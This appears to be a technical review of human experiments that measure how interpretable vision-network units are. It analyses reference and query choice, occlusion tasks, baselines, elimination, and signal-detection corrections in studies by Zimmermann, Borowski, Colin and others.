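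The same data show that a unit's score depends on which references people see. Units that were easy with photographs tended to be easy with synthetic images in only some of the networks. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, since each unit's score with each kind of reference is based on about 30 answers. Still, a researcher who finds a unit "interpretable" with one kind of reference cannot assume that people would understand it as well with the other.

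MACO may be a better test of synthetic references for vision transformers. Fel and colleagues gave 174 online participants the occlusion task for output units of three networks, including a transformer. Participants chose correctly more often with MACO images than with images made by the older method. The older images did not help significantly more than having no references. Fel and colleagues did not include photographs as references, so their experiment does not show whether MACO images help as much as photographs. Output units are also a special case, because each has a category, such as "white shark", that participants may recognize and name.

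### Do clearer pictures belong to easier units?

Researchers can also get better-looking references by choosing which units to show. The nine hand-picked units in Experiment I were mostly ones whose synthetic images had looked especially clear to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Participants did not do much better on these units than on the 36 random ones, which suggests that a clear appearance is not a good guide to usefulness.

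They did only slightly better, and the advantage was significant only when Borowski and colleagues combined both kinds of reference in an analysis of variance (p = 0.035). The separate tests gave p = 0.59 for photographs and p = 0.18 for synthetic images. These results are compatible, since combining the data can reveal an advantage too small to detect in either condition alone.

The separate tests could detect only fairly large effects. Ten participants gave 90 answers about hand-picked units and 360 about random units with each kind of reference. If all answers were independent, the difference between the two groups of units would be uncertain by about 6 points either way with photographs and 9 points with synthetic images. A five-point difference could easily go undetected, so the two non-significant results are poor evidence that selection makes no difference. The two p-values also don't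 show that selection mattered more for synthetic images. The researchers would have to test whether the effect of selection differed between the two kinds of reference.

The significant result is also fragile. Analysis of variance assumes normally distributed errors, which is doubtful when many scores are close to 100%. The separate tests don't make this assumption. Also, all nine hand-picked units came from the pooling branch, while the random units came from all four, but this probably made little difference because accuracy was similar across branches.

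A larger limitation is that the analysis treats the ten participants as a sample of people but doesn't treat the units as a sample. It can indicate whether other people would probably find these nine hand-picked units easier than these 36, but not whether another hand-picked set would show the same advantage. To test that, a researcher would need many more hand-picked units rather than more participants.

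## How does the choice of query images change the result?

The query images determine how hard a two-choice task is and which part of a unit's behaviour it tests. Suppose a unit responds to striped fur. If the queries are a zebra and a swimming pool, someone who thinks the unit detects animals will choose correctly. If they are a zebra and a brown horse, the participant must have noticed the stripes. If they are two zebras in different settings, even someone who knows about the stripes may have to guess. Participants could therefore score near 100% or near 50% on the same unit with the same reference images.

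### Queries from the two extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task on nine networks of very different sizes to find out whether units had become easier to understand as image models grew. They began with queries that made the task as easy as possible. At each end of a unit's ranking, they used the 180 most extreme photographs as references for 20 possible trials and the next 20 as queries, one per trial. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million pictures, so the correct query was always in the top 0.02%.

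With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The networks' classification accuracy varied widely, but most differences between their two-choice scores were not significant. Taken alone, this result suggests that people understand the units of all nine networks fairly well, but it could also mean that the questions were easy enough to answer with only a rough idea of each unit.

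### Less extreme queries

The researchers then made the queries harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, a version trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept the references the same. The correct query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations ("medium" difficulty), the 95th ("hard") or the 85th ("very hard"). A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs do. The wrong query also became less extreme, presumably coming from the matching percentile at the bottom of the range.

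With photographs as references, accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel call even the first drop drastic. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to 50% at the one harder level they tested. That level was medium according to the paper's text but hard according to the chart's legend. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that interpretability is "far more limited than it first appears".

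They describe the medium task as only slightly harder than the easy one, but the step is larger than it sounds. The easy queries came from ranks 181 to 200, whereas the 99th percentile of 1.28 million photographs is at about rank 12,800. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected simply because the two queries are closer together. For a rough idea of how much, suppose that a unit's activations follow a bell curve and that people's sensitivity, d′, shrinks in proportion to the gap between the queries. Someone who scores 80% on the easy task would then score as follows:

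| Difficulty | Approximate rank of the correct query | Gap between the queries, in standard deviations | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 190 | 7.2 | 80% (assumed) |
| Medium (99th percentile) | 12,800 | 4.7 | 71% |
| Hard (95th percentile) | 64,000 | 3.3 | 65% |
| Very hard (85th percentile) | 192,000 | 2.1 | 60% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and both assumptions behind them are crude. They suggest that a participant's score could fall by about nine percentage points from easy to medium difficulty even if the participant understood the unit as well as the easy score implied. Scores with synthetic references start lower, so they have less far to fall before they reach chance. The same calculation lowers the 65% that crowdworkers scored with synthetic references in 2021 to 60% at medium difficulty and 57% at hard. A result close to chance is therefore less surprising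 than it looks, but it does mean that synthetic references are of little use for finer distinctions.

Scores fell for almost every unit as the query images became less extreme, but the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score on the easy task, which used the most extreme queries. A researcher therefore can't assume that people thoroughly understand the units that score highest on that task.

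Easy scores can still be informative when the drop in score is unrelated to them. If every unit had lost exactly 15 points, for example, the units would have kept the same order. The correlation between units' scores at two difficulty levels would be a better measure of how much the order changed. Chance also makes the comparison less precise. If a unit has 30 answers at each level and its score falls from 80% to 65%, that 15-point fall is uncertain by about 22 points either way.

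Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level. When the researchers checked those 63 separately, they still found a rapid decline in accuracy, so the oversight doesn't explain the result.

### Does one peak mean one kind of content?

One objection to the harder task is that the references may no longer explain the queries. For example, the distribution of a unit's activations might have a large peak in the middle and a small separate peak at the top, and the photographs in the small peak might activate the unit for a different reason from the rest. Participants could then learn nothing from those references about a query from the 95th percentile, so it would be unfair to expect a correct answer.

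Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel raise this objection themselves. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found that each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly on both sides. They infer that the harder queries belong to the same peak as the easy ones, and so probably reflect similar behaviour.

The 15 units checked came from GoogLeNet, but participants in the harder task judged units from the two ResNets. A more basic problem is that a distribution can have one peak even if the top photographs activate the unit for a different reason than those slightly further down.

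A hypothetical unit responds to cats, which appear in 1% of a dataset's 1.28 million photographs. Its activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for photographs without cats and on 3 for photographs with cats. Cats are too rare to make a visible bump, so the combined distribution has a single peak near 0 and a smooth tail. Practically all of the 200 photographs with the highest activations would show cats. Near the 99th percentile, only about one photograph in four would show a cat, and near the 95th, only about one in fifty.

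Suppose a unit responds mainly to cats. A participant who saw its reference images would correctly conclude this, but in a hard trial, usually neither query image would contain a cat. The correct query would activate the unit more strongly for some other reason, such as a furry texture or a certain colour, and the references might not reveal that reason. The participant would then have to guess, despite being right about the unit's main feature.

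Polysemantic units can cause the same difficulty. For example, a unit might respond to both cats and cars, but slightly more strongly to cats. Its reference images might then all show cats, while many of the photographs at the 99th percentile of its activations show cars. This could happen even if the distribution of activations had one smooth tail.

So the single peak is weak evidence that the harder task is fair. Whether the task needs to be fair in this sense depends on what the researcher wants to know. Most photographs activate a unit moderately, and later layers receive those activations as well as the extreme ones, so someone who claims to understand what the unit computes should be able to say something about those photographs. But if the claim is only that the unit responds most strongly to cats, a hard trial without cats does not test it.

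The experiment also does not show whether people failed because they could not understand the units' moderate activations or only because they lacked suitable references. Showing them some references from the same percentile as the queries would help separate these explanations.

Some methods for describing units in words already treat the moderate range separately. Clustered Compositional Explanations (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a unit's activations into five ranges and describes each one. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such descriptions track the activations of ResNet-50 units over a whole dataset, using a second model to judge which photographs fit each description. Descriptions with three concepts for each range had an average correlation of 0.15 with the activations, compared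 with 0.14 for a single three-concept description from a similar method that uses only the highest activations. Treating the ranges separately therefore helped very little, even though it allowed five times as many concepts. But both methods chose from a fixed list of concepts that lacked many of the animal species these units respond to, so this result is not good evidence that all the ranges share the same content.

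### Two copies of one photograph

Researchers can make the query images harder to tell apart while still making them from photographs that strongly activate the unit. In the 2021 occlusion task by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants choose between two partly hidden copies of one such photograph.

The task is meant to test the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how an intervention, such as covering a dog's head, changes the unit's response.

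The photographs came from the 20 that activated the unit most, out of about 600,000. The researchers covered part of each photograph with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position for the square and kept the copy with the highest activation and the copy with the lowest. The copy with the highest activation was the correct answer. Participants saw up to nine maximal references but no minimal ones, which could have helped them eliminate the wrong copy.

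Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the square area that mattered most to the unit
- no references

Crowdworkers were 60 ± 3% accurate without references, significantly lower than the 66% to 68% they averaged with each of the four kinds of reference. (For synthetic images, the paper gives 68% in the abstract and 67% in the main text.) Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds.

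The blurred reference photographs showed participants where to look. If people did poorly with ordinary photographs mainly because they couldn't find the relevant part, blurring should have helped. It didn't noticeably help, but it also removed context that might have made the visible part easier to recognize.

The task is harder to interpret than the standard one because participants scored 60% even without references. They could often guess that hiding the main object would matter more than hiding the background, and simple strategies like this do about as well as people without references. The references therefore added only six to eight points, whereas crowdworkers who saw photographs in the standard task scored 34 points above chance.

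The change of queries may also explain why the 19-point advantage of photographs over synthetic images in the standard task disappeared in the occlusion experiment. Both experiments tested units of InceptionV1, and the occlusion experiment included all nine units from the standard task. But the researchers also changed the display, since only the standard task had minimal references, so the new queries may not account for the whole difference.

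Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The researchers measured this with the relative activation difference,

$$\frac{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{original}}},$$

where $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are the activations for the two copies and $a_{\text{original}}$ is the activation for the uncovered photograph. If the original activation is 10 and the copies give 9 and 4, the relative difference is 0.5. The differences varied widely, even though every original photograph activated its unit very strongly. Accuracy rose with the difference in both of the network branches that the researchers tested, and the trend was stronger in the pooling branch.

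Some of this variation probably comes from how much space a unit's feature takes up. The square covers about 16% of the picture. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole photograph, the square removes roughly 16% of the activation wherever it is placed, so the two copies hardly differ. If the unit responds to a single eye, one square can remove almost all of the activation while the other removes almost none. Someone could therefore understand a texture unit perfectly and still have to guess. Comparing scores only among trials with similar activation differences would reduce this problem.

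Accuracy also varied considerably between units. Participants did especially well on a unit in mixed5a that seemed to respond to yellow and black, which were easy to spot in both the reference and query images. For most units, accuracy was close to the average or only slightly above chance. For one unit in mixed3b, participants scored clearly below 50%, so they were probably following a misleading cue rather than guessing.

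A photograph with a coloured square on it is no longer a natural image, so the network might respond to the square itself. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after covering part of it. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the squares probably did not disrupt the whole network. But this check could miss an effect on a single unit. For example, a unit that detects edges might respond to the border of the square without any change in the labels.

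The researchers acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't precisely cover the important part of every picture. They suggest more complex interventions for future work.

Fel and colleagues used the same design to test MACO under four conditions: MACO images with the mask over unimportant areas, MACO images without it, images made by the older method, and no images. Each participant saw one condition but answered questions about VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The mask made no significant difference to how well people did with MACO images. Participants found the transformer significantly harder than the other two networks, which did not differ significantly from each other.

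The important change was from channels to output units. A participant who recognizes a shark in the synthetic image for "white shark" can choose the copy that shows more of the shark. Success at this task doesn't show that similar images would help people understand a channel in the middle of the network, where there may be no familiar object to recognize.

### Testing the whole range

The two-choice experiments that use query images from the extremes of a unit's activation and the occlusion experiment both depend on a few unusual photographs. Adding query images from the harder percentiles widens the range of activations tested, but still covers only a few points in it. Some researchers who evaluate written descriptions of units have argued for sampling the whole range.

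Oikarinen and colleagues criticize a common test in which people look at a unit's top photographs and rate how well a description fits them. They object that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. For a unit that responds to dogs, the description "animal" has perfect recall, because every top photograph shows an animal. The test would not reveal that cats and fish leave the unit inactive.

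A two-choice task with extreme queries has a similar weakness. The wrong query comes from the bottom of the range, so participants may seldom see the near misses that would expose such a mistake.

One remedy is to take examples from several levels of activation. EleutherAI, a research organization, does this for features in language models. For each feature, it selects text passages from different tenths of the activation distribution and adds random passages that do not activate the feature. A language model then predicts, from an explanation of the feature, which passages activate it. Experimenters could choose query images for a two-choice task in the same way and report accuracy separately for each pair of levels.

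*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study by Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng, measures how well a description fits a unit over an entire dataset. For each image $i$, let $a_i$ be the unit's activation and let $c_i$ be 1 if the image fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

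where $N$ is the number of images, $\mu$ stands for a mean and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation. "Animal" now scores poorly for the dog unit, because many images fit the description without activating the unit. A description that is too narrow, such as "black poodle", also loses points, because it misses most of the images that do activate the unit.

Computing this score directly would cost about $600 per description, with three people labeling all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. A small random sample is cheaper but usually contains no examples of the concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a particular breed of dog, a random sample of 180 images has about an 84% chance of including none of them.

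The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which means they pick the most informative images more often and then correct for this in the final calculation. They first use SigLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, to estimate which images fit the description. They are then more likely to pick an image if the product of its activation and this estimate, each measured relative to its average, is far from zero. They spread one fifth of the sampling probability evenly over the dataset so that every image can be picked. In the final calculation, an image that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling gets a tenth of the weight. This method reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The same correction could be used in a two-choice task because its score is also an average over trials.

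Mistakes by the people who label the images are a further problem, because even a low error rate can produce more false sightings of a rare concept than real ones. The researchers estimate that labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, were wrong 23% of the time. Instead of taking a majority vote, they calculate the probability that the concept is really present. Suppose that 5% of images contain the concept and two out of three people say that a certain image does. The majority says yes, but the probability is only

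$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 + 0.95 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77} \approx 15\%.$$

If all three say yes, it rises to 66%. In the main version of the method, SigLIP's estimate for the individual image replaces the fixed 5%. This and the sampling cut the cost by a factor of about 40, so the researchers could evaluate 1,000 unit-description pairs for $2,160, with 180 images per pair and three people per image.

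Linear Explanations did best of the five methods for generating descriptions, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. It is the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods use only strongly activating images and so produce descriptions that are too specific.

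A yes-or-no description of something rare can't match a graded activation closely, so a correlation of 0.2 is less poor than it sounds. If a unit's activations followed a bell curve, a description that picked out exactly the top 1% of images would have a correlation of only 0.27. The limit is higher when a few images produce much larger activations than the rest, as often happens in real networks. The score therefore depends on both how well a description identifies the unit's preferred content and how much of the unit's behaviour any single concept could explain.

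## What should the scores be compared with?

In a two-choice task, someone who guesses is right half the time, so researchers usually compare scores with 50%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, for instance, took 50% as the expected score for a network whose units made no sense to people. But a participant who knows nothing about a unit can sometimes do better than that. One query may look like the more likely answer even without references, or it may so clearly match the minimal references that the participant picks the other by elimination. If people can reach 60% in these ways, a score of 65% is only 5 points above what they can get without understanding the unit.

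### Hiding the references

The simplest check is to hide the references. When Borowski and colleagues did this in Experiment I, participants scored close to 50%. But the ten participants gave only 450 answers without references, so their score is uncertain by almost 5 points either way, and a true baseline of 54% could easily have looked like guessing. This uncertainty hardly matters for a score of 92%, but it would matter when comparing two networks whose scores differ by 3 points.

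The no-reference condition measures only what people can infer from the queries. It hides the minimal references as well as the maximal ones, so participants can't use the minimal references to rule out a query. They could therefore score near 50% without references and still often choose by elimination in the normal task.

The choice of baseline matters more in the 2021 occlusion task, which shows two partly covered copies of one photograph, because crowdworkers scored 60% without references. Scores with references were 66% to 68%, which is 16 to 18 points above chance but only 6 to 8 points above the score without references.

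### Strategies that ignore the unit

Zimmermann and colleagues also worked out how well a person could do in the occlusion task by following a simple rule that takes no account of the unit. They tried four such strategies on the 180 photographs in the experiment, ten for each of 18 units:

- The centre strategy picks the copy whose square is farther from the middle, because the important objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle.
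- The main-object strategy picks the copy that leaves more of the most prominent object visible. Three of the researchers judged this by eye.
- The variance strategy picks the copy whose square hides the plainer area, such as a patch of blue sky. A program measures plainness as the standard deviation of the hidden pixels.
- The saliency strategy picks the copy whose square hides the area that people are less likely to look at, according to DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture.

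The main-object and variance strategies did best, at about 63%. Participants with references therefore scored three to five percentage points higher than a program that only measures how plain a patch of pixels is.

These strategies work because the network learned to recognize objects and every photograph in the task activates the unit strongly, so whatever activates the unit is more likely to be on the main object than in an empty patch of sky. Someone can know this about image-recognition networks in general without knowing anything about this particular unit.

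The main-object strategy's score depends on how the researchers combined their judgements. The 63% is the average of three people's scores, with random choices wherever someone could not identify a main object. A majority vote instead gave 70 ± 2%, higher than the average participant's score with any kind of reference. The vote was partly random in 58 of the 180 trials, because too few of the three people had a clear opinion or the only two who did disagreed. To reach 70% overall, the vote must have been right in roughly 75% to 80% of the other trials.

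A majority vote is not a fair comparison for individual participants, though, because it cancels out some mistakes. If three people are each right 63% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 69% of the time. A majority of three participants who each score 67% would be right 75% of the time. So the 70% does not show that people would have done better by ignoring the references.

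The fairest way to measure how much the references add is to compare people who saw them with people who did not, since both groups bring the same habits to the task. The strategies help estimate how much accuracy could come from cues unrelated to the particular unit. They show that such cues exist, but not that participants relied on them.

### Agreement between participants and strategies

Accuracy alone can't reveal which cues people used, because two people can both be right 65% of the time while making quite different choices. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compared answers trial by trial. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two decision-makers agree after allowing for lucky matches:

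$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of trials on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. For example, if two participants each choose the left-hand copy half the time, they would agree on 50% of the trials by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.4$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

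Average kappas were at most 0.40, whether participants were compared with each other or with strategies. People would agree to some extent just because they are often right. If two participants are each right 67% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will make the same choice on about 56% of trials, which gives a kappa of about 0.12. Values near 0.4 suggest that people also share cues, including some that lead them to the same wrong answers.

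Participants agreed most with the saliency strategy and least with the centre strategy, although the variance strategy was more accurate than the saliency strategy. (The researchers left out the main-object strategy because it had no clear answer in about a third of the trials.) Participants may often have preferred the copy that left the most eye-catching part of the picture visible. But the references could have directed them to the same part, so the agreement doesn't prove that they ignored the references.

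Participants were about equally accurate with all four kinds of reference, but kappa was higher among those who saw unaltered photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images, meaning that their choices were more alike. People who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people get more consistent information from photographs because they are more used to them.

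Each person completed only 18 main trials, so the kappa for a single pair of participants is uncertain by nearly 0.5 in either direction. Only averages over many pairs are informative, and they can't show which strategy a particular person followed.

### Elimination

Elimination is mainly a concern in the standard task, since the occlusion task has no minimal references. In interviews after the 2020 experiments, the few participants who mentioned elimination said that comparing the minimal and maximal references gave them a crucial clue. Borowski and colleagues call elimination the "exclusion criterion" and varied the display in Experiment II because of it.

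Accuracy in Experiment II tended to be higher when the display included minimal references. These can help people rule out one of the two choices, but they can also help people work out what the unit responds to. Every display included maximal references, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to make elimination harder. They had noticed that the two sets of references often show different kinds of things. If the minimal references are monkeys and one query is a monkey, a participant can rule it out and choose the other.

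In their first experiment, which used the ordinary display with units from ResNet-50, participants chose correctly 78.8 ± 1.5% of the time. In the second, the researchers chose nine minimal references for each unit from its 400 least activating photographs, taking them from the same ImageNet categories as its maximal references. If there were too few, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. Accuracy fell slightly, to 76.2 ± 1.6%. They also tested directions in the network's activations, each meant to represent one pattern, and accuracy did not fall (83.5% before the change and 85.1% after).

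These results could mean that elimination by category was never very important, but Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the matching had only partly worked. Matching the references can also create a new shortcut. If both sets of references show birds and only one query is a bird, the bird is the obvious choice. To prevent this, the wrong query would have to come from a matching category as well.

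### Replacing the maximal references

In 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver tested elimination more directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took trials from the 2023 study of nine networks and replaced the maximal references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs should reveal little about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on the maximal references would have to guess. Participants could still use the minimal references to answer by elimination.

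| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Answers | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Participants scored significantly above 50% for both networks. If people eliminate the wrong query with certainty in a fraction $e$ of trials and guess in the rest, their score is $0.5 + e/2$. They would need to eliminate it in 20% of trials to score 60%, and in about 7% to score 53.6%.

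If the baseline were 60%, the 92% that participants scored with natural references in Experiment I would still be 32 points above it, but the 65% that crowdworkers scored with synthetic references in 2021 would be only 5 points above it. Nobody has measured this baseline for InceptionV1 or for synthetic minimal references, and it could be different for either. It would probably be lower with less extreme queries, because the wrong query would look less like the minimal references.

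Elimination also adds fewer than 10 points to the ordinary score for ResNet-50, even if the baseline is right. With ordinary references, people would get many of the trials that they could solve by elimination right anyway. Let $m$ be the fraction of trials in which the maximal references make the answer clear. If this happens independently of elimination, participants have to guess only when both fail, and

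$$\text{score} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)(1-e).$$

Colin and colleagues measured a score of 78.8% in their first experiment, which gives $m = 0.47$ if $e = 0.2$. If people could not eliminate at all, the score would fall by about 5 points, to 73.5%. It fell by 2.6 points when Colin and colleagues matched the categories. The two experiments are therefore consistent if the matching prevented about half of the elimination, but both scores are too uncertain to confirm this.

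### Does the control isolate elimination?

The control measures elimination alone if participants can learn nothing from the middling photographs. This is probably close to true for a unit that responds to something rare, such as cats, because photographs from the middle of its range would show a jumble of things but no cats.

Other units respond to something that most pictures contain to some degree. Suppose a unit responds to fine vertical lines. Its minimal references would have none, the middling photographs would have a few, and the correct query would be full of them. A participant who compared the two sets could notice that the lines increase from left to right and choose the query with the most lines. This person has understood something important about the unit, but the control counts the correct answer as part of the baseline, so subtracting the baseline would remove some real understanding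 from the score.

Minimal references can have the same effect without the middling photographs. If all nine show smooth, blurred backgrounds, a participant may correctly infer that the unit responds to sharp detail. Whether this counts as elimination is partly a matter of definition, because the participant started from what the unit does not respond to but ended up with a correct idea of what it does respond to.

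The middling photographs can also lower the baseline. If several of them resemble the wrong query, participants may choose it even though the minimal references could have helped them rule it out. But people who find nothing in common among the pictures on the right may pay more attention to the left than usual. The control could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much people rely on elimination in the original task.

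Two more conditions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, participants would see middling photographs on both sides. Any score clearly above 50% would then have to come mostly from the queries. This would be useful because the near-chance score without references came from InceptionV1, and the queries for ResNet-50 may be easier to guess. In the other, participants would see the ordinary maximal references on the right and middling photographs on the left. Their score would measure how well people do without minimal references.

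### Percentages and sensitivity

Even with a perfect baseline, researchers would have to decide how to correct for it. The obvious method is subtraction, which treats a 10-point gain as the same improvement anywhere on the scale. If improvement is measured in sensitivity (d′) instead, the value of a 10-point gain depends on the starting score.

In signal detection theory, each query gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the references, and these impressions vary randomly around an average. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for the correct query and the wrong one, measured in standard deviations. The participant chooses the query with the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions is $d'$ on average, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ because both impressions vary. The participant is right whenever this difference is above zero. This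 leads to the formula used earlier for d′, solved here for the proportion correct:

$$\text{proportion correct} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

In Experiment I, the 82% score with synthetic references corresponds to a d′ of about 1.29, and the 92% score with natural references to about 1.99. This 10-point difference is about 0.7 in d′, roughly twice the 0.36 for the 10 points between 50% and 60%.

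Converting a network's average score to d′ can give a different result from averaging the d′ values of its units. If half of the units score 95% and the other half 65%, the average score is 80%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.19. But the units' d′ values are 2.33 and 0.54, which average 1.44. Two networks with the same average score can therefore differ in average d′ if scores vary more between units in one network than in the other.

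### Does the correction reverse the order?

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* argues that this order reverses when each score is measured from its own baseline, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. The published percentages give 26.4 points for ViT-B/32, so the 27 may come from a less rounded score.

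The table below compares subtraction with two other ways to make the correction. The corrected figures were calculated for this report from the published percentages and do not appear in either study.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Measured baseline | 60.0% | 53.6% | |
| Score minus baseline | 23 points | 26 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Score minus baseline, divided by the room left above the baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 | ResNet-50 |
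| d′ for the score minus d′ for the baseline | 0.99 | 1.06 | ViT-B/32 |

Dividing each network's gain by its possible gain accounts for the smaller room for improvement above a higher baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (0.575), while ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (0.569), so ResNet-50 is slightly ahead. If the unrounded score for ViT-B/32 were 80.6%, which would explain the published gain of 27 points, its result would rise to 0.582 and it would be ahead again.

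Dividing in this way gives the same result as solving the earlier formula for $m$, the fraction of trials in which the maximal references make the answer clear. It therefore assumes that people either know the answer or guess. Psychologists once used a similar assumption, the high-threshold model, to explain how people detect faint signals. If $p$ is the chance of truly detecting a signal, the model predicts

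$$\text{hit rate} = p + (1-p)\times\text{false-alarm rate}.$$

The model predicts a straight line on a graph of hits against false alarms. According to a text from the National Academies, the measured points form a curve instead, which is one reason researchers rejected the model. This evidence comes from a different kind of task, so it doesn't prove that the division is wrong here, but it makes the assumption behind the division less plausible.

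The comparison by d′ avoids this assumption but needs another. The d′ values for the measured scores are 1.35 and 1.19, and those for the baselines are 0.36 and 0.13. Subtracting one from the other assumes that the evidence from maximal references simply adds to the evidence from elimination. Suppose instead that the two kinds of evidence have separate random errors and that people combine them as well as possible. In that case the squares of the d′ values add up, and the contribution of the maximal references is

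$$\sqrt{1.35^2 - 0.36^2} \approx 1.30$$

for ResNet-50 and 1.18 for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is ahead again, even though both calculations use signal detection theory. The published reversal therefore depends on the choice of scale, and on how people are assumed to combine what they see on the two sides of the screen.

Sampling error makes the order still less certain. After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points. Colin and colleagues read an uncertainty of ± 2.0 points for ResNet-50's original score from a chart in the 2023 study. If the score for ViT-B/32 is equally uncertain, the lead is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so it could easily be zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the confidence intervals in the control treat every answer as independent, even though each participant gave 40 answers and answers about the same unit are likely to be similar.

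The scores also vary between studies. Colin and colleagues considered their 78.8% for ResNet-50 a successful replication of the 83% from 2023. But the difference of 4.2 points is larger than the 3 points between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in the original study, and larger than sampling error would usually produce. The two studies recruited people on different websites and did not use exactly the same units and photographs. If ResNet-50's score were 78.8%, ViT-B/32 would be ahead by every measure in the table, even without a correction. Comparing a new score for one network with an old score for the other would be unfair, but the example shows that a difference of this size between studies is enough to change the order.

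Most differences between the nine networks in the 2023 study were not significant, so there was not much of a ranking to reverse. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had decided that a difference had to be at least 10 points to matter in practice, and the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 is well below that both before and after subtraction.

The evidence that the two baselines differ is stronger. They are 6.4 points apart, with an uncertainty of about 3 points if the answers are independent. One network can therefore score a few points higher than another partly because people find it easier to recognize what its units do not respond to. To correct for this properly, researchers would need to measure the score and the baseline on the same units, with participants from the same source. They could then check whether the units with the highest scores are also the easiest to solve by elimination.

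## Do participants know when they are right?

A participant who guesses correctly gets the same score as one who recognized what the unit responds to. Confidence ratings and response times can help tell them apart, since someone who is guessing should usually choose "not confident". Ratings can also show whether people are often sure of wrong answers. This is worse than guessing because it means the references are misleading them, and outside an experiment they would have no reason to look for a better explanation.

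At best, a confidence rating separates guesses from answers based on something the participant saw in the pictures. A high rating does not prove that the participant understood the unit. People who answer by elimination are probably confident too, since a few of Borowski and colleagues' participants called such choices trivial.

### Confidence and speed in Experiment I

When participants answered correctly, they gave the top confidence rating much more often with natural references than with synthetic ones (p < .001). They were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experiment II showed the same pattern.

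People's extra mistakes with synthetic references can't explain the difference in confidence, because the comparison includes only correct answers. But some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that people either know the answer or guess. With synthetic references they were wrong 18% of the time, so they would also have guessed correctly about 18% of the time, and 18 of every 82 correct answers (22%) would be luck. With natural references it would be 8 of every 92 (9%). The larger share of guesses with synthetic references could therefore explain some of the difference in confidence.

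Guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference in speed. To account for the whole 3.7-second gap, guesses would have to take about 28 seconds longer than other answers. Participants were probably slower with synthetic images even when they found the right feature. This fits comments from a few of them that these images were exhausting to understand.

Response times are hard to interpret without the ratings. People usually respond faster when they are confident, as *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* confirmed for simple visual decisions, but they also respond fast when they click carelessly. In the occlusion task, crowdworkers took roughly 4 to 9 seconds per trial, and longer with references than without. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that people decided carefully, but looking at nine extra pictures takes time whether or not they help.

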